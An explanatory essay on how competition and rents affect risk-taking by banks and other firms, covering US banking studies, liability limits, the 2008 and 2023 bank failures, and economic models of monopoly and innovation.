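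A bank close to a newly opened border should face more new competition than one far away, because branches cost less to run when they are near the parent bank. When Wyoming opens to banks from Montana, for example, a bank in Sheridan, near the northern border, should be affected more than one in Cheyenne, in the far south. Jiang and colleagues therefore weighted each potential rival state by one divided by its distance from the bank, so a state 100 miles away counts three times as much as one 300 miles away.

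This lets researchers compare banks in the same state and the same year, which removes the effects of recessions, taxes and any other change that affects all of a state's banks equally. Corbae and Levine applied the method to bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995. A company at the 75th percentile of exposure to competition had a market value, relative to the assets on its books, about 50% lower than a company at the 25th percentile. Its risk, measured by how much its share price moved from day to day, was 56% higher.

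The franchise-value hypothesis predicts both results, but the second may exaggerate the change in behaviour. When a bank loses franchise value, its shares are worth less, so their price swings by a larger percentage even if its lending stays the same.

Jiang and colleagues found that banks facing more competition lent more to firms with low profits and to firms closer to default. This is better evidence of a change in behaviour, because thinner margins alone would not change which firms the banks lend to.

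Opening the borders often gave nearby banks new markets as well as new rivals, because many of the agreements were reciprocal. Expansion can make a bank safer by spreading its loans more widely, or riskier by taking it into unfamiliar markets. Earlier research on a related reform, the end of limits on branching within states, reached a different conclusion. Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan found in 1998 that this reform made the banking system safer overall, and argued that the threat of takeover had pushed managers to make better lending decisions.

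### Towns of 6,000 people

The ideal experiment would randomly vary barriers to entry across otherwise identical markets, according to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. A nineteenth-century American law came fairly close to this. It required the founders of a national bank, one with a federal charter, to put up at least $50,000 in capital if the town had up to 6,000 inhabitants and $100,000 if it had more.

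The rule applied only to new banks. Once a census showed that a town had grown past 6,000 people, a new bank there needed twice as much capital to open. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, used the censuses of 1870, 1880 and 1890 to compare towns just above 6,000 people with towns just below. The two groups were similar in most other respects, including railway access and distance from large cities.

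They estimated the effect by fitting a line on each side of the cutoff:

y = a + J × D + b × (population − 6,000) + c × D × (population − 6,000).

Here y is the outcome over the next ten years, such as whether a bank failed, and D is 1 for towns with more than 6,000 people and 0 for the rest. The terms with b and c allow the outcome to vary with town size for other reasons. J is the jump in y at 6,000 people, which is the estimated effect of the higher barrier.

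Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"*, later reran the analysis. They obtained the same main results:

| Outcome over ten years | Average | Effect of the higher barrier |
|---|---|---|
| New national banks per town | 0.21 | 0.21 to 0.27 fewer |
| Growth of existing banks' loans | 27% | 12 to 15 percentage points less |
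| Existing banks that failed | 4% | 7 to 9 percentage points fewer |

Existing banks behind the higher barrier were also about 8 percentage points less likely to hold substantial amounts of property seized from defaulting borrowers. They seem to have had more capital relative to their loans, though that estimate is less certain. All of this fits the franchise-value hypothesis.

In this study, competition increased risk even though the banks had no deposit insurance, no central bank to lend to them in a crisis and no prospect of a government bailout. This makes it more plausible that competition could also increase risk in industries where the government does not guarantee firms' debts. Depositors could have punished reckless banks by withdrawing their money, but they may not have been able to tell which banks were reckless. In Matutes and Vives's model, uninsured savers do not restrain a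 bank whose risk they cannot see.

Most of the towns had only one or two national banks. In Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model, the first few competitors in such a market usually make banks safer. The results count against that part of their argument, at least for this period.

The prospect of new rivals was enough to change how banks behaved. In towns where no new bank opened during the decade, the higher entry barrier still reduced existing banks' loan growth by 14 to 18 percentage points. Carlson and colleagues also found that lending slowed soon after the government published the census, before new banks had much time to enter. This agrees with Hellmann and colleagues' point that franchise value falls as soon as owners expect more competition. A study that measured competition by the number of banks would have missed the effect in these towns.

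But Carlson and colleagues suggest that banks in markets with low entry barriers expanded their lending to take up the available business and discourage newcomers. A bank that grows fast may have to accept worse borrowers, even if its owners fear failure as much as before. The higher failure rate could therefore come from competition for market share, lower franchise value, or both.

The size of the effect on failures is also uncertain, and less reliable than its direction. A reduction of 7 to 9 percentage points is possible only if banks just below the cutoff failed at about twice the average rate. The estimates use fewer than 300 observations of banks above the cutoff, and at the average rate only about 11 of those would have ended in failure.

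Calef and colleagues tested how much some of the other results depend on the details of the analysis. When they dropped the most extreme 1% of values at each end, the estimated effect on loan growth shrank to between about 7 and 11 percentage points, and most versions were no longer statistically significant. The effect on entry weakened when they controlled for the growth of local farming and manufacturing, but this also left them with far fewer towns near the cutoff. They did not run these checks on the failure result. In the March 2024 update of their comment, they still judged the original findings to be mostly robust.

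### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because cause and effect are hard to separate in comparisons between countries. Corbae and Levine's examples, such as stable markets attracting new banks, would make competition look safer than it is. If this were the main problem, studies that corrected for it should find competition more harmful, but Havránek and Žigraiová found that they were more favourable to competition than studies that ignored it. The usual statistical corrections may not work well, or the bias may differ between sets of countries.

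The studies also measure different things. Carlson and colleagues followed banks that were already in business when the barriers changed, which are the banks with rents to lose. A comparison between countries covers the whole banking system, often long after its market opened. By then inefficient banks may have closed, and the survivors may be larger and better diversified. Competition could make established banks more reckless for a decade and still eventually leave a country with a sounder banking system.

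The type of entrant may also matter. In an earlier study of the 1930s, Mark Carlson and Kris Mitchener found that local banks facing a large, diversified rival either became more efficient, which helped them survive, or left the market. Small new banks in nineteenth-century towns were not diversified in this way. The higher capital requirement also meant that any new bank above the cutoff was likely to be larger, so Carlson and colleagues cannot fully separate the effect of fewer entrants from that of larger ones.

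The evidence supports a fairly narrow version of the franchise-value hypothesis, in which banks that have relied on barriers to entry tend to lose value and take more risk when those barriers fall. The evidence does not show that concentrated banking systems are safer because they are less competitive, and it gives regulators little reason to approve a merger in the hope of making banks more careful. Two American studies of small towns and state borders are also a weak basis for predicting how much riskier banks in other countries would become if their barriers to entry fell.

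Even where protection from competition makes banks safer, the public gets less credit. The protected banks in the nineteenth-century towns failed less often, but they also lent less. In a model that Corbae and Levine fitted to American data, a monopoly bank takes 27% less risk than banks in a market of three, when a 9% reduction would be best for the economy. It also cuts lending by 56%, when the best reduction would be 24%.

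Corbae and Levine argue that regulators could open a market to competition without making banks more fragile if they also limited bank borrowing and encouraged executives to care about their bank's long-term value. Their data offer some support but do not establish cause and effect. Banks with more debt were riskier, and the link between debt and risk was stronger at banks where large institutional investors held more of the shares. Corbae and Levine take such investors as a sign that executives are under pressure to think about the long term. If they are right, making owners put in more of their own money reduces risk most at banks where the owners have real influence over the people who approve loans.

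## Losses a firm does not bear: lessons from 2008 and 2023

Owners who fear losing a franchise are careful only in proportion to what they themselves could lose. In the 2008 financial crisis, government rescues reduced even those losses, and several very profitable firms turned out to have taken enormous risks. In 2023, Silicon Valley Bank lost a valuable franchise in two days.

### The cap on deterrence

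*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed people and firms that are too poor to pay for the harm they might cause. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of damage like one that does $30,000, because either would take everything they own. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on making it safe.

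Shavell counted only the assets a firm already has. Franchise value adds to them, since owners also lose it if a disaster closes the firm. Suppose a firm can spend x million dollars on precautions, which cut the chance of a disaster to

p = 10% × exp(−x/50).

Every $35 million of precautions halves the chance. If a disaster would cost the firm itself L million dollars, the firm minimises x + p × L. Another million dollars of precautions reduces p by about a fiftieth, so the firm stops spending when p × L/50 = 1, which gives

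p = 50/L.

The table shows the result for a disaster that would do $100 billion of harm in total. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| What the firm itself would lose | Spending on precautions | Remaining chance of disaster | Average harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 or less | 0 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 35 | 5% | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 150 | 0.5% | 500 |
| 100,000 | 265 | 0.05% | 50 |

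Shavell proved the same pattern more generally. Firms with very few assets take no care, and above some threshold, firms with more assets take more care.

Rents greatly reduce the risk of disaster in this example. A firm with $10 billion to lose is one-tenth as likely to cause a disaster as one with $1 billion. But it is still ten times as likely to cause one as a firm that had to bear the whole harm, and spending another $115 million on precautions would remove the difference. If competition halved the $10 billion firm's worth, its chance of causing a disaster would double to 1%. The size of the shortfall in precautions depends on how well they work. If a few cheap ones removed nearly all the danger, even a firm with little to lose might take them.

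A firm that bears only part of the harm may also take on projects it should reject. The firm with $10 billion at stake expects a project like this to cost it $200 million ($150 million for precautions and an average loss of $50 million), so it will go ahead if the project earns $400 million. But when harm to other people is included, the average cost is $650 million, which is more than the project earns. With the right precautions, that cost would fall to $315 million and the project would be worth doing.

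Courts can reduce the problem by making firms pay only if they were negligent, because a firm can then avoid all liability by taking enough care. Suppose a court expects a firm to spend $265 million on precautions, and legal damages are all the firm could lose. A firm with about $37 billion at stake would comply, even though the harm could reach $100 billion. The firm with $10 billion would still choose to be negligent, because it would pay an average of only $200 million in damages.

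Another remedy is to require firms to insure against the full harm they could cause. As with deposit insurance, the premium has to reflect the risk. Shavell warns that if the insurer can't see how careful a firm is, a fully insured firm may be more dangerous than an uninsured one. A government could instead require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets, but this can keep out firms that ought to be allowed to operate, as Shavell (2005) argues in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. An asset requirement would also protect existing firms from competition, as the capital rule for new banks did in nineteenth-century American towns.

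Regulators can require precautions directly if they know which ones are needed. They have the most reason to do so when a firm, such as a chemical company or an AI developer, could cause harm far greater than the firm's total value.

### Rescues that preserve the franchise

A firm's owners lose even less if they expect the government to save it. In 2008 American officials feared that Citigroup, the country's third-largest bank, would fail and make the financial crisis worse. They agreed to cover part of any losses on $306 billion of its assets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). The bank stayed open and its shareholders kept their shares. The government received stock and warrants (rights to buy shares) in return for the guarantee, which never paid out.

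Expecting a rescue can make a firm less careful even if the rescue costs taxpayers nothing. Suppose the firm with $10 billion to lose believes that the government would save it four times in five, with its value intact. Its expected loss from a disaster falls to $2 billion. It cuts its spending on precautions from $150 million to about $69 million, and the chance of disaster rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. Competition that destroyed four-fifths of the firm's value would have the same effect. A rescue that takes part of the owners' stake, as Citigroup's did, leaves them some reason to be careful.

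In 2023 regulators treated owners differently. They closed Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank without rescuing the shareholders, but they protected depositors whose accounts were over the insurance limit. The FDIC estimates that protecting those depositors cost $16.7 billion, which it charged to 110 other banks with large uninsured deposits.

The franchise-value argument still holds under this kind of rescue, because owners still lose everything when their bank fails. But the rescue weakens another restraint on risk, because large depositors now have less reason to check how their bank is run, as the Congressional Research Service points out.

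In 2010 Congress had limited this emergency power to banks that had already closed, so the FDIC could no longer use it to keep a bank like Citigroup open. But owners care about what a government would do in a crisis, and a government that fears a collapse may find another way to help.

### Banks that fail together

Franchise value gives a bank a reason to avoid failing, but no reason to avoid failing at the same time as its rivals. If ten banks each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year and their risks are independent, the chance that at least half of them fail that year is about one in 16,000. If they all hold the same assets, there is a 5% chance that all ten fail at once. Each bank's owners face the same risk in either case, but the public is worse off when the banks hold the same assets. Other banks can take over the customers and loans of a single bank that fails, which is impossible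 if all ten fail together.

Expected rescues can make this worse. If a government would let a single failing bank close but would rescue ten that failed together, each bank's owners are better off holding the same assets as the other banks, because they then lose their franchise only if their bank fails alone.

Market power may increase this shared risk. *How does competition affect bank systemic risk?* (Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu, 2014) measured how closely banks' risks moved together, while most earlier studies had looked at each bank's risk separately. It found that banks facing more competition took more diversified risks, which made the banking system less fragile. A World Bank article on the findings recommends sound capital requirements and better credit monitoring, and warns that barriers to entry can make a banking system more fragile.

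This is a correlation, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the comparisons in the wider debate about competition and stability. But it would help explain how protected banks could fail less often individually and still be more exposed to a general crisis. Some models of AI races assume the extreme case, a disaster that strikes every firm in the industry, however careful.

### Managers who expect to leave

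The people who choose a bank's risks may not stay long enough to care about its franchise. The protected bank in the earlier example can earn a safe 4 every year or take a gamble with an even chance of earning 20 or failing. Its franchise is worth 40, so its owners want it to lend safely. Suppose its manager receives a fixed share of each year's profit and, like the owners, discounts the future at 10% a year. If the bank fails, the manager loses the job but keeps past bonuses.

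In the last year before leaving, the manager must choose between a share of 4 and an even chance of a share of 20, and takes the gamble. The table shows what the manager chooses when more years remain, assuming the manager makes the most profitable choice in each later year.

| Years left in the job | Profit the manager shares if the bank lends safely this year | Profit the manager shares if it gambles this year | Manager's choice |
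|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 10.0 | Gamble |
| 2 | 13.1 | 14.5 | Gamble |
| 3 | 17.2 | 16.6 | Lend safely |

The manager is careful until the last two years in the job. More franchise value would make no difference in those years if the extra profits came after the manager had left. Paying the manager in shares that cannot be sold for several years would help, if investors can recognise the risks and value the shares lower because of them.

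Even a bank run entirely for its shareholders might combine a cautious main business with reckless trading. Conflicts between managers and owners are another explanation for this combination, which economists have often described as a clash of cultures between conservative bankers and risk-loving traders.

### How safe profits can finance larger bets

UBS, a Swiss bank, earned a steady return of more than 30% on the capital it used to manage rich people's money. In just two years it built up a large portfolio of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. It lost over $50 billion in 2008 and needed a rescue. The insurer AIG was one of only three American companies with the highest credit rating. In 2005 it began selling protection on securities backed by mortgages and other loans, and in 2008 it lost more than $100 billion. Washington Mutual made a profit on consumer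 and small-business banking but lost $22 billion on subprime mortgages.

These firms had a lot to lose, so the franchise-value hypothesis predicts that they would have been careful. *Bank profitability, leverage constraints, and risk-taking* (Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu, 2019) argues that the firms' profits may have helped them take the risks. Most models of franchise value fix the amount a bank can gamble with. If a bank can choose the amount, safe profits make lenders willing to lend it more, and a large enough gamble can be worth risking the franchise.

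In a simplified example, a bank has a safe core business of 100, funded by insured deposits, and can borrow more for side investments. Safe investments earn 1%, while risky ones earn 8% nine times in ten and otherwise become worthless. The new lenders charge no interest because they have first claim on the bank's assets. They will lend only if the owners' stake is worth at least 10% of the bank's total assets, because owners with a smaller stake would gain more by diverting the money to themselves.

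The risky investments earn the owners an extra 6.2% of the amount invested on average, but carry a 10% chance of losing the core profit. The owners therefore benefit from choosing them only if they invest a large enough amount.

| | Less profitable bank | More profitable bank |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from the core business | 11.5 | 14.0 |
| Smallest gamble worth taking | 18.5 | 22.6 |
| Largest gamble that lenders will finance | 12.5 | 92.9 |
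| Owners' choice | Safe investments | The gamble |

The more profitable bank needs a larger gamble to make the risk worthwhile, as the franchise-value hypothesis implies. But its higher profit increases the amount it can borrow by much more than it increases the gamble it needs. If the gamble fails, the core business brings in 114, and the new lenders take the first 93. That leaves 21 for depositors who are owed 100, and the insurer pays the other 79.

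The result depends on how easily banks can borrow. If the owners' stake had to be worth 12% of assets instead of 10%, the more profitable bank could finance a gamble of only 12.5, so it would choose safe investments. Martynova and colleagues suggest that this is why so many of the banks in trouble in 2008 were in rich countries, where borrowing was easier. They also find that banks gamble more when new lenders have first claim on the assets, because older creditors then bear more of the loss.

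Other explanations are possible. Some banks may have been profitable only because they took risks, but the high profits at UBS and AIG came from their safer businesses. The firms may also not have understood the danger. Martynova and colleagues reply that mortgage lenders knew about the risks and that market prices partly reflected them, but that doesn't show that the leaders of UBS or AIG knew how much they could lose. The three firms were also chosen because they got into trouble, so they can't show how often profitable firms take such risks.

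Even so, the model shows that the simple argument is incomplete. Existing rents discourage a gamble of a given size, but a bank can also borrow against them to make the gamble bigger. Protecting a bank's profits without limiting its borrowing could therefore increase risk.

### A franchise that depositors can take away

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited the money they raised, and it put much of that money into long-term bonds. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with 41% at similar large banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. Its main capital ratio was 12%, while the average for those banks was 10%.

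When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. The accounts still showed most of them at cost, so the capital ratio did not reflect the loss. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to ask for over $100 billion more on March 10. Regulators closed the bank that morning. A week before the announcement, 23 of the 24 stock analysts whose ratings the Federal Reserve counted had recommended buying or holding the bank's shares.

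Investors had a reason to think that banks like this were still valuable. Banks usually pay savers less than the market rate, and the difference widens when interest rates rise. Drechsler, Savov and colleagues (2023), in *Deposit Franchise Runs*, calculate the value of these future profits as

D × [(1 − β)r − c] / (r + δ),

where D is the bank's deposits, r is the long-term interest rate and β is the share of market interest that the bank passes on to savers. The yearly cost of serving depositors is c, and δ is the share of deposits that leave each year in normal times. With β = 0.4, c = 1.2% and δ = 10%, a bank with deposits of 100 has a deposit franchise worth −2.6 when interest rates are 1.5%, and 8.6 when they are 4%.

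Long-term bonds do the opposite, so a bank can use them to protect against a fall in its franchise value. This protection fails if depositors leave, because the bank keeps the losses on its bonds but loses the profits that were supposed to offset them.

The following example compares two banks that each owe depositors 100. Higher interest rates have reduced the value of each bank's assets from 110 to 98, and r is now 4%.

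| | 94% of deposits uninsured | 40% of deposits uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| Assets minus deposits | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Deposit franchise if everyone stays | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Value of the bank if everyone stays | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Deposit franchise if uninsured depositors leave | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| Value of the bank if uninsured depositors leave | −1.5 | 3.1 |

Both banks are solvent as long as their depositors stay. If the uninsured depositors leave, the bank on the left becomes insolvent, so each of them has a reason to withdraw before the others. The bank can fail this way even if it can sell all its assets immediately at full market value. The bank on the right survives the same panic, so its depositors have less reason to start one.

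Drechsler and colleagues estimated these values for 714 American banks. On average, the deposit franchise rose from about 0% of assets in 2021 to 11% just before Silicon Valley Bank failed, while the banks' other assets lost about 8% of their value. Among large banks, Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic stood out as vulnerable to a run, and all three failed.

The estimates came after the first failures, so they show that the theory fits the crisis but not that it could have predicted it. They also depend on rough assumptions about how long depositors stay. Drechsler and colleagues conclude that fewer than 1% of banks were at risk of a run, whereas Jiang and colleagues, who did not estimate the value of deposit franchises, put the figure at about a third.

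Management contributed to the run. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* describes a bank that focused on short-run profits and protection against falling interest rates, and removed hedges that would have protected it if rates rose. When the bank's own tests revealed problems, it changed the tests' assumptions. Its board did not hold managers accountable. One director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. The owners' stake in a valuable franchise did not lead the people running the bank to protect it.

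Enough capital would let a bank survive the loss of its uninsured depositors. Drechsler and colleagues show that to be safe at any interest rate, a bank would need capital equal to its uninsured share of deposits multiplied by 1 − β. The bank with 94% uninsured deposits would need 56 for every 100 of deposits, and the other would need 24. Smaller changes in interest rates would require less. A regulator who relied on franchise value to make the first bank careful would be relying on profits that could disappear in a day, just when the bank most needed them to stay solvent.

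## Monopoly and research: from Schumpeter and Arrow to the inverted U, 1942 to 2026

A valuable franchise can make a bank careful because its owners could lose it. The effect of rents on research is less straightforward, because a firm with secure profits has less to gain from an invention that would partly replace them, but the hope of new profits is a strong reason to invent. Economists have argued since 1942 about whether monopoly speeds up research or slows it down, and there is still no single answer that fits the data for every industry.

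### Schumpeter's case for large firms

Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that large firms with some protection from competition produced much of economic progress. They could raise money more easily than small firms and put their ablest people in charge of more of an industry. Schumpeter observed that a modern company sets up a research department as soon as it thinks it can afford one.

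Protection also lets a firm keep what its research earns. If rivals could copy a new product at once, its price would fall to cost and nobody would recover the development expense. Schumpeter regarded high profits as prizes for successful innovators. Even in the prosperous 1920s, about half of American corporations lost money or earned too little to justify the effort, but he thought a few spectacular successes tempted investors to keep trying.

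One of Schumpeter's examples was the Aluminum Company of America, a single seller that kept improving. From 1890 to 1929, the price of its basic product fell by about 91% after inflation, and output rose from 30 tonnes to 103,400. The example shows that a monopolist can innovate, but not that competing firms would have done worse. Schumpeter, in turn, complained that his critics took it for granted that many small firms would have done as well.

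Schumpeter called a monopoly position "no cushion to sleep on", because a firm had to stay alert to keep it. Other economists suspected that monopoly made managers complacent. John Hicks remarked that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life" (quoted in Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021, *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*).

According to Econlib's *Joseph Schumpeter*, Schumpeter never made completely clear whether innovation comes from having a monopoly or from the prospect of winning one. Most economists now think it comes from the prospect.

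### Arrow's replacement effect

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) compared what a cost-saving invention would be worth to a monopolist whom nobody could challenge with what it would be worth to an inventor who could license it to a competitive industry.

Suppose that demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q the quantity sold, and that each unit costs 60 to make. An invention cuts the cost to 50. With a unit cost of c, a monopolist earns most by making (100 − c)/2 units, for a profit of

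((100 − c)/2)².

The monopolist's profit therefore rises from 400 to 625, a gain of 225.

In a competitive industry the price is 60 and firms sell 40 units. The inventor can earn 400 by charging them a royalty of 10 a unit, which takes the whole cost saving and leaves the price at 60. Society could gain 450 if the price fell to the new cost of 50, because buyers would save 400 on the 40 units they already buy and gain another 50 from buying 10 more.

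Research costing 300 would therefore be worthwhile for the inventor but not for the monopolist. If it cost 425, neither would pay for it, although society would benefit.

The monopolist gains less because the new profit replaces an old one, which economists call the replacement effect. Its size depends on the invention:

| Unit cost falls from 60 to | Monopolist's gain | Inventor's gain from licensing | Possible gain to society |
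|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 20.25 | 40 | 40.5 |
| 50 | 225 | 400 | 450 |
| 10 | 1,625 | 2,025 | 3,250 |

For a tiny improvement, the inventor gains about twice as much as the monopolist, because the competitive industry makes twice as many units. When the cost falls to 10, the inventor's most profitable price is 55, which is below the old cost of 60, so the old process disappears. Economists call such an invention drastic. The inventor then gains 400 more than the monopolist, an amount equal to the monopolist's former profit.

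Schumpeter had considered a similar-sounding charge, that big firms suppress improvements to protect the value of their old equipment. He answered that a firm seeking profit will adopt any method that raises its future income. Arrow's monopolist would adopt the new method because it raises profit from 400 to 625. The replacement effect reduces how much the monopolist will spend to find the method, but not its willingness to use it.

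Arrow and Schumpeter disagreed less than this suggests. Arrow used "monopoly" to mean a market that no innovator could enter, and he counted a temporary monopoly open to challengers as closer to competition. He also accepted that a large corporation with many research projects can spread its risks, and that a monopolist may find it easier to keep the benefits of an invention.

That last concession matters where patents are weak. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, points out that an inventor who cannot license a process gains only from using it. Suppose the inventor is one of ten equal firms that make 4 units each. If that firm cannot expand, the invention saves it only 40, much less than the monopolist's gain of 225.

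Arrow's ranking can also reverse for new products. A monopolist can sell the old version to some customers and the new one to others, and may earn more from both than a newcomer could earn from the new product alone. *Product Innovation Incentives* compares a monopolist with a newcomer that would have to compete against the old product's seller. In one model, it finds that the monopolist has the stronger incentive to innovate exactly when the new product is better than the old one.

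### When a rival could get there first

In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered a monopolist that could lose its position to whoever patented the next invention. They treated research as an auction in which the firm that spends the most gets the patent.

Suppose a rival patents the process with a cost of 50, while the old monopolist still has a cost of 60. If each firm chooses its output taking the other's as given, the price settles at 70. The rival earns 400 and the old monopolist 100. The rival would therefore spend up to 400 to win the patent. The monopolist would earn 625 with the patent and 100 without it, so it would spend up to 525.

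Of that 525, 225 is the gain in Arrow's calculation and 300 is the loss the monopolist avoids by keeping the rival out. Existing rents weaken the motive for research when they are safe, but strengthen it when a rival's invention could take them away. A threatened monopolist spends on research to protect its existing rents, just as a bank with a valuable charter lends carefully to avoid losing it.

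The public may get nothing for this spending. Suppose that the rival's process also costs 60 a unit, so it saves the monopolist nothing. If the rival used it to enter the market, each firm would earn about 178. The monopolist would pay up to 222 to prevent that, so it would outbid the rival and leave the patent unused. Schumpeter thought that firms usually had good technical or commercial reasons for not using their patents, but they can also do this to keep a competitor out.

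Gilbert stresses that the result holds only if the highest spender is almost sure of winning, there is no other way into the market, and the rival cannot make a deal with the monopolist. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that if firms can sell patents, a rival that is better at research will always win the race. In the example, the rival could then sell the patent to the monopolist for anything between 400 and 525. The market would still have only one seller, but the rival would have done the research in the hope of being bought out.

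Jennifer Reinganum objected in 1983 that research spending buys only a better chance of discovery. If the table's profits for the drastic invention are yearly, a challenger who makes the discovery a year sooner gains 2,025, while the monopolist gains only 1,625 because the old process would have earned it 400 that year anyway. The monopolist has as much to gain as the challenger only if a rival is otherwise certain to make the discovery, since it would then lose the 400 in any case. When that is uncertain, the monopolist spends less on research and is more likely to be overtaken.

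For smaller improvements, the monopolist can instead invest more than a possible entrant. Gilbert reports that it is easy to construct plausible examples in which the monopolist invests at more than twice the entrant's rate. Established firms thus have more reason to pursue improvements that would let a rival share their market than those that would make their own products obsolete.

### Races for a single prize

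Many firms that do research have no rents to protect. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modelled a race among identical firms for one prize. Each firm spends x at the start, which buys it a discovery rate h. If W is the value of the prize, H the sum of all the firms' rates and r the yearly discount rate, a firm expects to make

W × h/(H + r) − x.

Suppose the prize is worth 1,000 and the discount rate is 10%. Spending 125 gives a firm a rate of 0.1 a year, which means an average wait of ten years. To double its rate, a firm must spend four times as much. The last column of the table gives the total spending that would maximise the firms' combined profit.

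| Firms in the race | Each firm spends | Total spending | Average wait for the discovery | Best total for the firms as a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 125 | 10.0 years | 125 |
| 2 | 110 | 220 | 5.3 years | 122 |
| 5 | 66 | 331 | 2.7 years | 109 |
| 10 | 39 | 388 | 1.8 years | 97 |

As more firms join, each spends less because it is less likely to win, but the discovery comes sooner. The firms also duplicate one another's work. Ten firms spend four times what would be best for them as a group, because each ignores how its own effort reduces the others' chances. The extra speed may still be worth the extra spending if the public gains much more from the discovery than the winner does.

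In Loury's model of a patent race, past research gives a firm no lead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* remarks that this is hardly a race, since no firm can pull ahead. In models where the first firm to complete a fixed amount of research is certain to win, a small head start can settle the contest. The follower knows the leader will respond to any challenge, so it gives up, and the leader can then take its time.

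Uncertainty gives the follower a better chance of catching up. Gilbert describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which the leader relies on its accumulated knowledge and cuts its spending, while the follower spends more to catch up. So a prize can produce intense effort or very little, depending on how far apart the firms are and how much luck is involved. Models of AI races also need assumptions about both.

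### The inverted U

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combines existing and prospective rents in one model. Philippe Aghion and his co-author Peter Howitt shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for their earlier work on growth through innovation.

Each industry in the model has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. If the leader innovated, the laggard would automatically learn the leader's previous technology and stay only one step behind, so the leader does no research. A laggard earns nothing. Level firms may collude to keep prices up, and more competition means less collusion between them.

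When competition increases, level firms earn less if they stay level, so they do more research to escape. The same change discourages laggards, because catching up would only make them level, and being level now pays less. Let π be a leader's profit as a share of industry sales, h the rate at which laggards catch up by copying, and Δ the share of a leader's profit that a level firm would gain by moving ahead. The research rates of a level firm, n, and of a laggard, m, are

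n = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

m = √(h² + n² + 2π) − h − n.

A rise in Δ increases n and reduces m. The table shows the results when a leader's profit is 10% of sales and copying occurs at a rate of 0.15 a year.

| | Full collusion | Some collusion | No collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level firm's profit, compared with a leader's | 50% | 22% | 0% |
| Research rate of each level firm | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Research rate of a laggard | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
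| Share of time that the firms are level | 44% | 33% | 28% |
| Steps forward per 100 years, including copying | 35.1 | 36.3 | 35.9 |

Innovation rises and then falls as competition increases, forming an inverted U. When firms collude, those with equally advanced technology have little reason to try to get ahead, so the industry spends more of its time neck and neck. Extra competition then raises innovation the most. When competition is fierce, one firm soon moves ahead, and the discouraged laggard is slow to catch up. In this example, though, competition changes who innovates much more than it changes total innovation.

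Aghion and colleagues tested the idea on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by the firms' American patents, giving more weight to patents that later ones cited often. Their measure of competition, c, was one minus the industry's average Lerner index, which they estimated as profit after the cost of capital, divided by sales. Allowing for lasting differences between industries and for changes common to all of them in a given year, they found that expected patents were proportional to

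exp(387.46c − 204.55c²).

The curve peaks at c = 387.46 ÷ (2 × 204.55), or about 0.947, which corresponds to a profit margin of roughly 5%. An industry with a margin of 10% would have about 36% fewer patents than one at the peak, and an industry with no margin about 44% fewer. The median industry was almost exactly at the peak, so the estimates don't imply that British industry in general needed either more or less competition.

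Successful innovation can give a firm market power, which would make competition look worse for research than it is. Aghion and colleagues therefore used changes in competition caused by privatisation, the European single market and rulings by the British competition authority, and the curve hardly moved. They found the same shape when they used research spending instead of patents, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

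Two other predictions of the model fitted the data. Technology gaps between firms were wider in more competitive industries, and the curve was steeper where firms were closely matched. These results make the explanation more convincing than if it rested only on a curve fitted to 354 data points.

### The curve in other data

Correa (2012), in *Innovation and competition*, re-examined the same British data and found a break in the early 1980s. In 1982 the United States set up a new appeals court for patent cases, which mattered because the original study had counted American patents. Once Correa allowed for the break, the inverted U disappeared. More competition was associated with more innovation up to 1982, but there was no relationship afterwards.

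Studies of American firms have found opposite effects of competition on innovation. Aamir Hashmi found in 2013 that innovation fell as competition increased. He showed that a model like that of Aghion and colleagues could explain this if American firms were less closely matched than British ones, but acknowledged that differences in the data could also be responsible. Correa and Ornaghi (2014), in *Competition & Innovation*, used patents and productivity growth in American manufacturing over more than two decades, and found faster progress in more competitive markets. Both studies concern the United States, so a difference between countries cannot explain their conflicting results.

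Griffith and Van Reenen list evidence for the inverted U from France, the Netherlands, South Africa and Switzerland, and conflicting evidence from Sweden and Japan. A Spanish study found that competition increased innovation, perhaps because weak firms innovated to avoid bankruptcy. Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U has held up reasonably well, though the average relationship is more often positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper, so she isn't a neutral judge of it. The average relationship is easier to defend than the curve. The model behind the curve allows a rising line, a falling line or a hump, depending on how closely matched the firms are, so it can fit almost any result unless researchers measure how closely matched they are separately.

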